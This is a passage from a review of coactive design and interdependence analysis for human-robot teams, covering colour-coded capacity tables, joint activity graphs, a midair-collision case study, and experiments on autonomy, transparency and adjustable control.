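The middle row follows directly from Johnson and colleagues' description. The other two rows are inferences from it about the robot, which can avoid obstacles by itself, and the human, who is elsewhere and cannot see the scene or control the wheels until someone builds an interface.

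The yellow pair in the middle row shows that the human could make the robot's interpretation more reliable. If the designer decides to support this relationship, three requirements follow:

- **Observability.** The human can't interpret an obstacle that she can't see, and her cell for sensing it is red. The robot therefore has to show her the obstacle.
- **Directability.** Her cell for driving is also red, so her judgement is useless unless it changes what the robot does. Her answer needs a way to reach the robot and alter its behaviour.
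- **Predictability.** The robot's yellow cell means that it will need help only some of the time, and she can't foresee when. She has to be able to count on it to notify her before it proceeds.

As Johnson and colleagues describe it, Fong met all three requirements with a single exchange on a handheld computer. Whenever the robot was uncertain, the screen showed an image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. The image made the obstacle observable, the answer directed the robot's next action, and the robot was predictable because it asked whenever it was unsure.

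The robot could decide for itself if no answer came in time because the human's cell was yellow, meaning her help was optional. If safety rules had required her approval before the robot crossed anything, her cell would have been orange and the robot would have had to stop and wait.

The design, which Johnson and colleagues call "clearly a sufficient solution", works only if the robot can tell when it is unsure, and a yellow cell doesn't show whether it can. Suppose the robot would misjudge ten obstacles out of 100, and the human answers 95% of its questions correctly. If the robot is unsure about seven of the ten, the human corrects nearly all of those and about three errors remain. If it is unsure about only two and confidently wrong about the other eight, about eight errors remain. Both figures leave out questions the robot asks about obstacles it would have judged correctly. The two robots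 would have identical colours in the table above, but a designer can show the difference by adding a row for the capacity to recognize uncertainty.

### Reversing the roles

The published example has only one alternative, with the robot as performer. The table below adds a second, with the human as performer. Its ratings are illustrative and come from neither Fong nor Johnson and his co-authors.

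| Capacity needed to avoid an obstacle | Remote human as performer | Robot as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the obstacle | Red | Orange |
| Interpret whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive through it or around it | Red | Orange |

This alternative is ordinary remote driving. The human driver depends entirely on the robot's camera and wheels, so the top and bottom rows show hard interdependence. She now needs a continuous view of where she is going instead of one still image, and steering controls instead of a yes-or-no button. She also needs to know how long the robot takes to respond so that she can brake early enough.

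Unlike the original table, this one shows in its middle row that the robot could help the human with the same judgement for which it needs her help. A person looking at a flat picture can easily misjudge a rock's height or distance, but a robot with a range sensor can measure both. A designer who noticed this might improve the original interface by displaying the obstacle's height and distance next to the image.

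Supporting both alternatives also gives the team a fallback. If the robot keeps asking about the same patch of grass, the human can drive the robot through it and then let it continue.

### Choosing mechanisms and checking their effects

A requirement can usually be met in more than one way. The robot's operator could watch live video and mark safe areas on a map, though this would take more bandwidth and more of her attention than an occasional still image. Johnson and colleagues say that choosing a mechanism will probably remain "more of an art than a science". They judge a mechanism mainly by whether it meets the requirement, but they also favour mechanisms that serve several relationships at once. For example, a regular progress report can help both a partner who needs to know the current status and one who is waiting for the task to finish.

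After adding each mechanism, the designer checks the whole system for new dependencies. The yes-or-no question, for example, requires someone to watch the handheld computer. If that person is responsible for five robots, she will have less attention for each question, more questions will go unanswered, and the robots will guess more often. The designer might then have to show her how urgent each question is.

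Removing a mechanism needs the same check. Engineers who improve the robot's obstacle recognition may want to drop the question and simplify the screen. If the robot's cell is still yellow, doing so would remove the human's only way to catch the robot's mistakes. Once the relationships are acceptable, the design goes through the usual tests of performance and ease of use.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

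The ratings are a matter of judgement, at least at first, because the designer often has to colour the cells before the robot exists. An engineer may also be optimistic about a machine she is building. If she colours the robot's interpretation cell green when it should be yellow, she may never consider having the robot ask the operator a question.

No published study appears to have tested whether designers who fill in the same table independently choose the same colours. The closest evidence comes from *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, in which Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) present a modified table developed at Delft. They asked two firefighters and three researchers to complete it together for a robot that searches a burning building. The participants could not easily agree on what counted as a role. One thought that a human who steers the robot by remote control is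 working jointly with it, but another said, "Teleoperating sounds like human support and not joint." If people in the same conversation classify the same arrangement differently, designers working separately may well do so too.

The study reports how consistently two people sorted the participants' remarks into themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This score does not show how consistently people rate the cells of a table, and the group filled in only one table together.

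Centeio Jorge and colleagues blame the confusion mainly on imprecisely defined tasks and suggest splitting "movement" into deciding where to go next and physically going there. Either party can decide, but only the robot can move its own body. The split would probably settle that argument, but it would not help two designers who disagree about whether 90% reliability deserves a green cell or a yellow one.

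The four colours also give only a coarse measure of reliability. Suppose two robots are each rated yellow on all ten steps of a job, and a robot must succeed at every step to complete it. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the job about 90% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes it only about 11% of the time. Their columns look the same, although the first robot may need no help and the second is nearly useless without it.

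Tai (2021), an engineer at ST Engineering Land Systems who wrote a thesis on human-machine teams, recommended stating the required specification for each capacity in the table. For example, "recognize a mug" could become "recognize a mug in dim light at least 95 times out of 100", which two raters could check in the same way. Tai also suggested looking for categories that do not depend on colour. Letters or symbols would help people who have trouble telling red from green, the most important colours to distinguish in the table.

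Ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues say that the table has to evolve with the design. When they analysed how a robot and a remote operator could pick up a hose, they rated the operator as able to see it because they had already built a basic video display. In a table made before the display was built, that cell would have had a different colour. A later software update can also change a cell's colour, and may change the supporters' cells too. Designers should at least record which version of the system each table describes.

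The table's developers reply that measured data can replace judgement. Once a robot is running, its engineers can count how often it misjudges obstacles and how often the operator's answers correct the mistake. This is a good answer for an existing system but a weaker one at the start of a project, when the table is supposed to shape what engineers build. Price's 1985 criticism of function allocation methods applies here too.

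Rough ratings are still useful if designers concentrate on the ones that would change the design. For the obstacle robot, whether the human's cell is yellow or orange determines whether the robot may go ahead without an answer. An early trial with a borrowed robot and a few dozen obstacles could be enough to decide the color. It matters much less whether the robot senses obstacles perfectly or almost perfectly if the operator would get the same image either way.

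### Adding trust to the table

Colours for capacity don't show whether a capable partner will do the work, or whether anyone will rely on it. In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw extended the table to include trust. A trust rating is most useful where it differs from the capacity rating. If a warehouse robot is rated green because it reads labels perfectly, but the workers recheck every box, the team gains little from the robot's ability. If the robot is unreliable and the workers trust it anyway, they may skip a check it needs.

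Centeio Jorge and colleagues object that this extension covers trust only in the performer, and they think trust is easier to assess and update in separate parts. Their interdependence and trust analysis replaces the colours with ticks and crosses that show, for each task, whether the party can do it, whether the party will do it, and whether external factors such as rules, safety limits and available equipment allow it.

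Willingness depends on the role as well as the task. In one example from Centeio Jorge and colleagues, a person is happy to carry a light object alone but doesn't want a robot's help. The same person might welcome help with a heavy object. A designer who rated only strength would miss this difference. The researchers also ask whether the machine is willing, because they treat machines as agents with intentions. An engineer who doubts that robots have intentions can ask instead whether the robot's software would choose the action.

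The user answers the three questions for the human working alone, the machine working alone, and the two working jointly. Each arrangement is feasible only if all three answers are yes. The rest of the table follows automatically. A party can perform the task with the other's support if it could do the task alone and joint work is also feasible. Centeio Jorge and colleagues demonstrate the rules with a human and a machine making fries.

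| Task | Constraint | Feasible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Wash the potatoes | None | All of them |
| Peel | The human won't do it alone | Machine alone, machine with human support, or both jointly |
| Chop | The machine may not hold a knife | Human alone |
| Fry | The human doesn't know how and is afraid of burns | Machine alone |

Separating ability from permission improves on the original color code, in which an orange supporter cell can mean either that the performer is too weak or that it needs approval. These two cases need different mechanisms. One participant in the firefighting session liked being able to say that a machine is able and willing to do something but not allowed to.

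Because the Delft table infers support from joint work, it can miss the soft interdependence that coactive design was meant to bring out. In the chopping row, the machine isn't allowed to hold a knife, so it can't chop jointly with the human, and the rules therefore exclude any support from it. But the machine could still pass the potatoes or point out that the slices are too thick, and the original table would record this help in green or yellow.

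Centeio Jorge and colleagues made this simplification because their first version asked about every role separately, which took 24 answers per task for a team of only two. Four researchers who tried it in pairs found it overwhelming and criticized its colours. The revised version needs nine answers. Some participants in the firefighting session then wanted more detail. Two asked for an option between yes and no, and others wanted criteria for choosing among the feasible arrangements, such as the effect on each partner's workload.

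Four of the five participants said the table would support planning. Three pointed out that its answers depend on the context, and one would not use it in a rapidly changing situation. That is a serious limitation for firefighters, though they could still fill in a table for each common type of fire beforehand. The evaluation didn't compare the table with the original or test a team designed with either one, so it can't show whether adding trust leads to better designs.

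## Joint activity graphs and the paths through a task

The 2014 table shows, row by row, who could do each piece of work and who could help. A designer also needs to know how the team would get from the first row to the last, and what it could do if a step failed. *Understanding Human-Autonomy Teaming through Interdependence Analysis*, a 2018 NATO symposium paper by Matthew Johnson, Micael Vignati and Daniel Duran of IHMC, addresses both questions. It replaces the ordinary task analysis at the left of the table with a joint activity graph, which describes the work without assigning it to anyone. It also divides the columns more finely and draws the possible routes through the table over the colours.

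### The graph

A joint activity graph is a tree that divides a whole activity, such as getting a team through a building, into smaller ones. Each branch is itself a joint activity graph, so a designer can take the branch for opening a door and reuse it in another task.

In the 2018 version, one of four rules says how the parts at each branching point combine.

| Rule | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
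| Sequential-and | Every part must succeed, in order | Turn the handle, then push the door |
| Sequential-or | Try the parts in order until one succeeds | Try the front door, and if it is locked, go round to the back |
| Parallel-and | Every part must succeed, and they can overlap | Hold the door open while a box goes through |
| Parallel-or | The parts can overlap, and one success is enough | Search two rooms at once for the same key |

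The designer assigns nothing in these examples to the human or the robot. She specifies the team only when she adds the columns, so she can use one graph to compare several teams.

The graph depends partly on the team, however. Vignati, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interdependence design principles in practice* that people grab things reliably, so a designer can leave a human's "grab" as a single item but may have to split a robot's into finding the object and choosing an approach. The designer therefore needs some idea of who might act before deciding how far to split the task.

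### Workflows and their risks

A column in the 2014 table stood for a team member or a role. In the 2018 version, it can also stand for an algorithm, an interface element or a particular human ability. A robot's single column might become two, one for its object detector and one for its motion planner, and the operator's might be split between her eyesight and the video display. Separating her eyesight from the display is useful because someone who recognizes a mug instantly across a table may fail to recognize it in blurred video.

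The designer puts a dot in each cell that represents a possible contribution to its row, then draws arrows between dots in successive rows. A chain of arrows from top to bottom is a workflow, one way for the team to complete the activity. A workflow can stay with the robot throughout, or move to the operator for one step and then back.

She then reads down each workflow to see where it is likely to fail, which the yellow, orange and red cells show. From a weak cell, she looks across the row for another dot, marking someone or something that could take over or help. If the robot's detector is yellow and the operator can recognize the object, the operator could click on it in the image. But this helps only if an arrow leads from that click back to the motion planner.

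The colours show ratings for the cells but not the arrows, although a handover can fail even when both parties are competent. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) describes a method that focuses on handovers. The analyst draws each party's actions in a separate lane, finds every point where one party's action leads to an observation by the other, and classifies how that exchange could go wrong. She then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. A designer could do the same for the arrows in an interdependence table.

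### Footsteps for a humanoid robot

Suppose a humanoid robot has to cross some rubble. Its software plans the footsteps and waits for the operator's approval. On the ten-level scale this is level 5, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.

That description fits very different designs. One screen might show only that the robot has found a path, with an "approve" button. The operator can refuse, but she has no grounds for doing so, and the planner may propose the same steps again. Another screen might draw every footstep on a three-dimensional model of the ground and let her drag one foot off a loose brick. Both designs have the same level, but a table with workflows would show an extra route through the second, in which the robot plans, the operator corrects one step and the robot walks.

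IHMC built something like the second design for a 2015 robotics competition. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) shows an interface from 2015 that let the operator click on the robot's next footstep and adjust it before the robot took it.

The same researchers later charted how their humanoid robot, Nadia, approaches a table to pick something up. The operator places a ring on the screen to mark where Nadia should stand, and the robot plans its footsteps and walks there. The researchers coloured footstep planning green because it rarely caused trouble. They coloured two items red because nobody had built them: a preview of the robot standing at its destination, and a calculation of whether it could reach the object from there. The operator had to judge the robot's position and reach from a noisy scatter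 of coloured points, so Nadia could walk into the table and fall.

The weak step is the choice of destination, which the human makes without information that the robot could give her. A better footstep planner would only make Nadia more likely to walk into the table. No level-of-automation rating for the footsteps would have revealed this problem.

### Avoiding a midair collision

Most airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). According to slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the current version uses radio replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out their range and altitude once a second. It shows these aircraft on a display and issues a traffic advisory when one may become a threat. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb or descend. Two aircraft with TCAS coordinate their advisories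 so that they don't both climb.

TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but a pilot can see it if the air is clear and she looks in the right direction. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Part of the activity | TCAS | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the other aircraft | Yellow: it must have a working transponder | Yellow: it must be visible, and she must look the right way |
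| Judge whether it is a threat | Yellow: measures range well but doesn't know anyone's intentions | Yellow: may know the other aircraft's instructions but judges distance poorly |
| Choose a manoeuvre | Yellow: only climbs and descents, and no advice near the ground | Yellow: can also turn, but can't be sure what the other pilot will do |
| Fly the manoeuvre | Red | Green |

Either party could do each of the first three steps, and only the pilot can do the last, which makes eight conceivable paths. The equipment supports four of them:

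- The pilot does everything by eye.
- She notices an aircraft on the display and judges the threat herself.
- She hears a traffic advisory, looks for the aircraft and decides what to do.
- She flies the manoeuvre in a resolution advisory.

The other four paths all require her to pass something back to TCAS. For example, she might see a glider without a transponder and want TCAS to work out whether the glider is on a collision course. TCAS has no way to accept her sighting. Adding one might not be worth the trouble, because she could supply only a rough distance.

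Another missing link, from TCAS to the pilot, would be more useful. The spoken traffic advisory warns her that an aircraft is near but doesn't give its position, so she has to study the display before she knows where to look outside. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), compared this with another alerting system that makes announcements such as "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". It found that such callouts could help pilots find the other aircraft faster, and has recommended that the FAA add direction, relative altitude, range and vertical movement to the spoken alerts. In coactive design, this is an observability requirement, because TCAS already has the information the pilot needs for her next step.

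The NTSB made the recommendation after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but its altitude limits ruled out a resolution advisory so close to the ground. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Its crew, wearing night-vision goggles, believed they had the airliner in sight, and a blocked radio transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind it. They had to rely on their eyes and on air traffic control, and had no sign that their visual search had failed.

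Investigators also simulated the encounter with a developmental collision-avoidance system for helicopters. The risk of a near collision fell by more than half, even though the airliner's altitude limits stayed the same. This result supports looking across the row for help when a path is weak, at least when the added path works in the same conditions.

Adding a path doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. The pilot's green cell in the last row means only that she can fly the manoeuvre. According to an FAA circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots who respond late to TCAS, or hesitate to depart from a controller's clearance, could lose much of the protection it provides.

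### How much extra paths can help

A strict division of tasks leaves out many possible arrangements. As an illustration that does not come from IHMC, suppose a job has *n* subtasks and either of two partners can perform each one. There are 2^*n* ways to divide the work. If the partner not performing a subtask may either support it or leave it alone, each subtask has four possible arrangements, and the job has 4^*n*. For five subtasks, that is 1,024 arrangements instead of 32.

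A designer can work row by row instead of examining all 1,024 paths, most of which will be useless. She then has 20 arrangements to judge, four for each subtask, followed by the handovers between rows.

A second path can make a subtask much more reliable. Suppose one partner succeeds 80% of the time and the other 90%. If their failures are independent, and the second can always try after the first has failed, both fail only 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so the subtask succeeds 98% of the time.

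The gain grows over a longer job. The table below assumes five subtasks with these success rates, all of which must succeed.

| Arrangement | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| First partner alone | 33% |
| Second partner alone | 59% |
| One partner attempts the whole job, and the other starts again if it fails | 72% |
| Each partner can take over from the other at any subtask | 90% |

Two complete but separate workflows are therefore much less valuable than workflows that cross, which is a good reason to draw the arrows between columns and build the interfaces they require.

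These figures hold only if someone notices every failure in time to try again. If the 80% partner goes first and the team notices only half of its failures, the success rate for a single subtask drops from 98% to 89% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9). If the team notices none of them, the rate is 80%, the same as if the first partner worked alone. The helicopter crew's mistaken sighting was a failure that was not noticed in time.

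Failures with a common cause also remove the gain. If the 90% partner fails only in cases where the 80% partner also fails, the two together succeed 90% of the time, the same as the stronger partner alone. A low approach over a city at night comes close to this, because TCAS withholds its manoeuvre advice near the ground and city lights can hide another aircraft from the pilot. Two yellow cells look the same whether the partners fail together or separately, so the designer has to ask what conditions make each cell yellow.

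### Running the graph in software

The 2018 graph was a design aid. By 2022, Vignati and colleagues had turned it into something that software can execute. They define a graph formally by five elements, (*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*):

- *J* is the set of smaller graphs inside it.
- *s* is a synthesis function, which calculates the result of the activity from the results of its parts.
- *I* and *O* are the activity's inputs and outputs.
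- *B* is a set of bindings, which specify whose output becomes whose input.

The synthesis function generalizes the "and" and "or" of the four rules. In Vignati and colleagues' example, going to lunch succeeds only if the group eats and pays. Changing "and" to "or" would count eating without paying as a success. The function can also be a minimum, a maximum or an average. The bindings now determine the order. Parts can run in parallel unless something constrains them. For example, one part may need another's output, as when a route must be planned before a robot can follow it.

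The bindings also define precisely what partners need to tell each other, a question coactive design had already raised. Information is relevant to an activity in progress if it matches one of that activity's inputs, or an input further back in the chain that feeds it. For example, a drone following a route depends on a plan, and the plan depends on the positions of obstacles. A new obstacle is therefore relevant to every drone whose route was planned around the old ones. A program called the JAG Engine tracks who is taking part in which activity and uses this to determine who should receive which information.

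The researchers tested the engine on a version of capture the flag. Drones tried to bring the enemy's flag home and could carry and place mines that disabled enemy drones. The simulated teams ranged from two drones and three mines to 20 drones and three mines, all using the same graph. When the drones pursuing the flag were disabled, others detected that no drone was working on that branch and took it up. Two drones heading for the same mine could detect the conflict and settle which would take it. Drones also planned routes around enemies that only a teammate could see.

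In one failure, a drone carrying a mine switched to fetching the flag and kept trying to grab it, but couldn't because it was still holding the mine. The arrow from one activity to the other didn't include the work of stopping the first one properly, so the researchers had to build clean-up procedures for interrupted activities into the system.

Vignati and colleagues conclude that teams whose members each made their own decisions did at least as well as centrally controlled teams, and coped better with lost messages and lost members. They report no scores, number of games or statistical comparison, so the study is weak evidence of better performance. It is better evidence that one graph can run on teams of different sizes. All the players were machines, though, and the games did not use the engine feature that lets people accept, reject or counter a proposed action.

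In a slide presentation, Johnson and colleagues compare the graphs with planners, behaviour trees and finite state machines, three common ways to program a robot's behaviour. They classify all three as designed for single agents. The contrast with behaviour trees is fair, since programmers usually write these for one agent and often leave the flow of data implicit. But the graphs differ less from earlier work than the comparison suggests. As Vignati and colleagues acknowledge, Keith Decker's 1995 TÆMS framework already described shared tasks as a hierarchy, combined the tasks' results with functions such as minimum and maximum, and recorded how one task enables or helps another. The graphs add the requirements for observability, predictability and directability.

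IHMC has also used the graphs to follow human teams. In a US military research programme, teams of three people searched for disaster victims in the video game *Minecraft* while software recorded their activities. In a 2022 log published by the ToMCAT project, "get-in-range" is part of one player's "search-area" activity.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions through Decision-Theoretic Reasoning*, gave such reports to an artificial adviser, along with measures of trust, leadership and other qualities from six other sources. The 13 teams it advised had the worst mission scores of any in the programme and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started, but they scored highest for collective effort, ahead even of teams with a human adviser. Because these teams had begun with lower game skills and the adviser had no model of the task itself,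 the study can't show whether the graph's reports helped or hurt.

### Is the analysis worth its cost?

An engineer might reasonably object that this analysis takes too long. She has to break down the task, find out what each algorithm and each person can do, rate the cells, trace the workflows and repeat much of this when the software changes. She also needs to understand both the robot and its operators, and few engineers are trained in both.

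IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, raise a related objection, that coactive design does not explicitly model "the work of coordinating itself" and does not scale as well as their own method to many humans and machines. They also criticize static diagrams for leaving out time. An operator who could easily handle each of three handoffs in a workflow will fall behind if all three arrive within ten seconds. IJtsma and Hargis model communication as work that somebody has to do, and simulate when it piles up. This answers the objection about timing but requires even more modelling, and they don't measure how much effort either method takes.

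IHMC's main way to reduce the effort is to reuse parts of graphs. Vignati and colleagues argue that reusing part of a graph also reuses the analysis of interdependence behind it, and that a fairly small set of patterns covers many activities. In capture the flag, all but one of the rules for combining results were standard logical operators, and the same graph served every team size. This supports the claim within one game, but nobody has shown how much of a graph carries over to a different job. The ratings don't carry over to a robot with different abilities.

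The charts for Nadia suggest that even a small analysis can be useful, since a single page was enough to identify two missing functions that would help prevent falls. But Calvert and colleagues don't say how long the charts took to make, or whether the engineers would have noticed the gaps anyway. They report that an operator took 38 minutes to teach Nadia to pick up and move a can of soup, and that the robot then repeated it in under two minutes. Each time comes from a single run and describes the interface, so these figures can't show whether the analysis was worth the effort.

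Some methods take less work than a full analysis. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) condenses the research literature into 14 rules of thumb for designing and evaluating technology that works with people. A team can apply these rules without drawing a table, but a general list can't show which arrow is missing from a particular design. A team with little time could start with the heuristics and save the full analysis for steps where a failure would be dangerous or hard to notice.

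## Controlled experiments on autonomy and interdependence

The theory behind the interdependence analysis table predicts that a team can perform worse as its machine becomes more autonomous if the partners cannot keep track of each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, using a computer game called Blocks World for Teams.

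### An error-free partner that shares nothing

In the game, one person and one software agent search nine rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order. Each player moves an avatar, sees only the blocks in the current room, and can't see the other player. The researchers made the agent error-free so that misplaced trust could not explain a poor result. It remembered every block it had seen but told its partner only when it had finished a task.

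The researchers built four versions of the agent and ranked them by the ten-level scale and by neglect tolerance, the time a person can ignore a robot before it stops doing useful work.

| Condition | What the human tells the agent | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each single action, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
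| 3 | Which colour to find or deliver | Which room to search |
| 4 | To achieve the goal | Everything, including whether to search or deliver next |

Twenty-four students at Delft, aged 19 to 39, practised the game, played it once in each of the four conditions and then ranked the conditions. The researchers analysed the rankings with the Friedman test, whose statistic is higher the more closely people's rankings agree. With 24 people and four conditions, a value above 7.8 is statistically significant, and 72 would mean everyone gave the same ranking.

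As the agent's autonomy rose, it became less demanding to work with (34.2), and people gave it fewer commands. It also became more opaque (49.7), meaning people found it harder to tell what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were expected.

The effect on speed is much less certain. Average completion time was shortest at an intermediate level of autonomy, but the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while a typical coordination error added perhaps 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues add that the most autonomous condition was not the fastest for 83% of participants (20 of 24), but this is weak evidence of a difference. If all four conditions were equally fast, that condition would still not be the fastest for 75% of people (18 of 24), and chance alone would produce a count of 20 or more about one time in four.

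The errors fit the prediction better, though the experiment's design made one kind almost inevitable. Both players sometimes wasted effort by holding blocks of the same colour, almost always in condition 4, the only condition in which the agent could pick a colour for itself. The agent also blocked its partner from entering a room far more often in condition 4 than in any other. People lost ten boxes in all, five of them in condition 4 and three in condition 1, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them out of order. The researchers attribute the five losses to opacity and the three to workload, but ten boxes are too few to establish either explanation.

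Participants preferred condition 3. When asked which team performed best, 63% chose it and 17% chose condition 4. It also ranked first among the agents they would like to play with again (22.2). One participant explained the choice as "automatic, but still have control".

### Why the team had trouble

The experiment supports the claim that more autonomy doesn't automatically make a better team. It can't show that opacity was the cause, because other things also changed between conditions. Each version of the agent accepted only its own highest-level commands, so in condition 4 people lost the ability to redirect the agent as well as to follow what it was doing. A person choosing rooms for the agent could also use what she had seen, while the agent choosing for itself had no information about it.

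A fifth condition, in which an equally autonomous agent announced which block it was going to fetch, would have helped. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out such support, pointing out that many real systems are just as opaque. That is reasonable for demonstrating the problem, but it means the experiment didn't test the solution. The experiment also didn't compare the interdependence analysis table with function allocation. All four conditions divide decisions between a person and a machine, and nobody used the table to design any of them.

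Schuster and Jentsch (2013), in *Increasing Robot Autonomy Effectively Using the Science of Teams*, drew a more specific hypothesis from an earlier report of this work. They proposed that high robot autonomy harms a person's situation awareness mainly when the task gives her little reason to deal with the robot. If she and the robot watch different rooms of the same building, what the robot sees affects her job, so keeping up with it is part of the work, but if they watch different buildings, every exchange is a distraction. Schuster and Jentsch said the hypothesis still needed evidence.

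### A robot that reports its actions

In a Delft study, *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) asked 72 people to work with an autonomous robot to rescue victims in a simulated disaster. The robot followed the same rules for acting with everyone, but its messages differed. A silent version sent messages only to request necessary help, a transparent version also reported its actions and findings, and an explainable version added reasons. An adaptive version gave each reason once and said less when time was short.

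Everyone did the task twice. In one round the person and the robot each had four victims to deliver. In the other they shared all eight, and the robot could no longer carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls.

The researchers paused each round to ask participants what the robot was doing, where it had been and what it had found. When the work was split, participants with the silent robot answered 18% of these questions correctly, about what they would get by guessing among five options. Those with a communicating robot answered 42% to 47% correctly. Communication raised trust and understanding, with no sign of extra workload. Teams with a communicating robot tended to perform better, but the paper reports no significant effect of communication style on team performance.

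When the work was shared, even people with the silent robot answered 56% correctly, which fits Schuster and Jentsch's hypothesis. However, three of the eight questions were different in that round, and two of them were about limitations the robot had revealed by requesting help. Teams performed worse when they shared the work, but the robot was also less capable in that round, so the study can't separate the effect of coordinating from the effect of having a weaker partner.

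### What people tell each other

A designer who wants an agent to share more has to decide what it should share. *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a second Blocks World experiment on what human players choose to say. Twelve people played in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight, and could talk freely. The researchers made the work more interdependent by requiring more complex orders of colours.

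Players had only two basic tasks, finding blocks and delivering them, but they talked about a wide variety of things. About 60% of their communication typically consisted of progress updates and reports of where particular colours were. Both are examples of soft interdependence, since a team could finish without them. This share rose as the required order became more complex. In simple games people mostly reported locations and assigned tasks, while in complex games they mostly gave progress updates.

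This is useful for designing an agent's messages, and it suggests that the agent in the first experiment withheld what people most wanted to know. But the paper calls soft interdependence a "performance factor" without reporting any measure of performance, and people may talk often about things that help very little. The researchers also don't report any statistical tests or the number of games. The six team sizes add up to 28 places, so the same people must have played in several teams.

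Sharing more information can make agents less effective. Verhagen and colleagues cite a Blocks World study by Li, Sun and Miller in which agents that shared only their goals were more effective than agents that also shared their knowledge of the world. The task included actions that the partners had to perform together.

### Separating observability from directability

The cooking game Overcooked has made it easier to change one requirement at a time. Two players control chefs who put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained a software chef whose behaviour depends on adjustable settings, such as whether to favour delivering dishes or filling the pot. Each of 116 people played with it in three ways: with the settings hidden, with fixed settings on display, and with settings they chose before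 each round.

After each round, people rated their partner on 21-point scales. The researchers adjusted the ratings for the team's score, so that a partner didn't look better merely because the round had gone well. Displaying the fixed settings raised predictability ratings by 1.8 points but had no significant effect on how effective or enjoyable the partner seemed. Letting people choose the settings raised the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings by almost a point each compared with the fixed display, but did not raise predictability ratings.

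Observability and directability therefore had different effects, which supports treating them as separate requirements. But the study is about preferences, and because the analysis holds the score constant, it can't show whether either requirement improves performance. People also chose the settings before the round started, so they couldn't correct the chef while it was working.

Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested a different kind of observability in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*. Their agent gave people its estimate of their goals. People felt they were collaborating better, but performance did not improve.

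Predictability can also come from preparation. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people documentation about their AI partner, a chance to train with it, or neither before a simulated surveillance mission. Those who trained with the partner worked out much of what the documentation contained and were more willing to experiment with different ways of controlling the AI, but they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes. Bowers and colleagues recommend using both documentation and training.

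No experiment appears to have varied observability, predictability and directability independently within the same task. Designers therefore can't tell which to build first when they can't build all three.

### Adjusting autonomy to the situation

Critics of function allocation doubted that a system could reliably decide when to change its own level of autonomy. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*, Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024) tested such a system in a simulated office, where a person and a robot sorted deliveries of books and documents. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up their labels, so neither could finish alone.

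Fifty people worked in five groups of ten, and each group used a different version of the robot for three eight-minute trials. Four versions had a fixed level of autonomy. The fifth adapted its level by following rules. For example, it answered the doorbell without asking, but asked which colour of label the person needed if it wasn't confident.

| Robot's autonomy | When it sees that it should change tasks | Average team reward |
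|---|---|---|
| None | Stops, or carries on regardless | 206 |
| Low | Asks what to do | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggests a task and waits for approval | 203 |
| High | Changes task and tells the person | 211 |
| Adaptive | Chooses among these responses | 220 |

The paper's abstract says performance was best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in reward were significant. The adaptive robot's lead over the highly autonomous one was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a difference that small would require roughly 250 people in each group. Teams with the highly autonomous or adaptive robot did accept significantly more deliveries than the other three groups. People also rated the adaptive robot most intelligent, at 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 for the rest.

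High autonomy caused no obvious drop in performance here, unlike in Blocks World. This may be because this robot told people when it changed tasks and always obeyed a command if they insisted. Coactive design would recommend both features, but the two games differ in too many other ways to credit these features with the result.

The study also shows how much of a burden coordination can be. People answered only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's questions, often missing them because they were busy. They responded to only 22 of the highly autonomous robot's 140 suggestions for changing their own work, and several found such suggestions annoying. The robot sometimes brought the wrong label, and people usually prepared a document to match it. This kept the score up, so the score partly hid how well the robot was cooperating.

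*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming research, reaches a conclusion similar to the Blocks World researchers'. In the robotics studies it covers, good teamwork depended more on keeping a meaningful role for the human and adapting autonomy to the task than on maximizing the robot's independence.

### Counting useful handoffs

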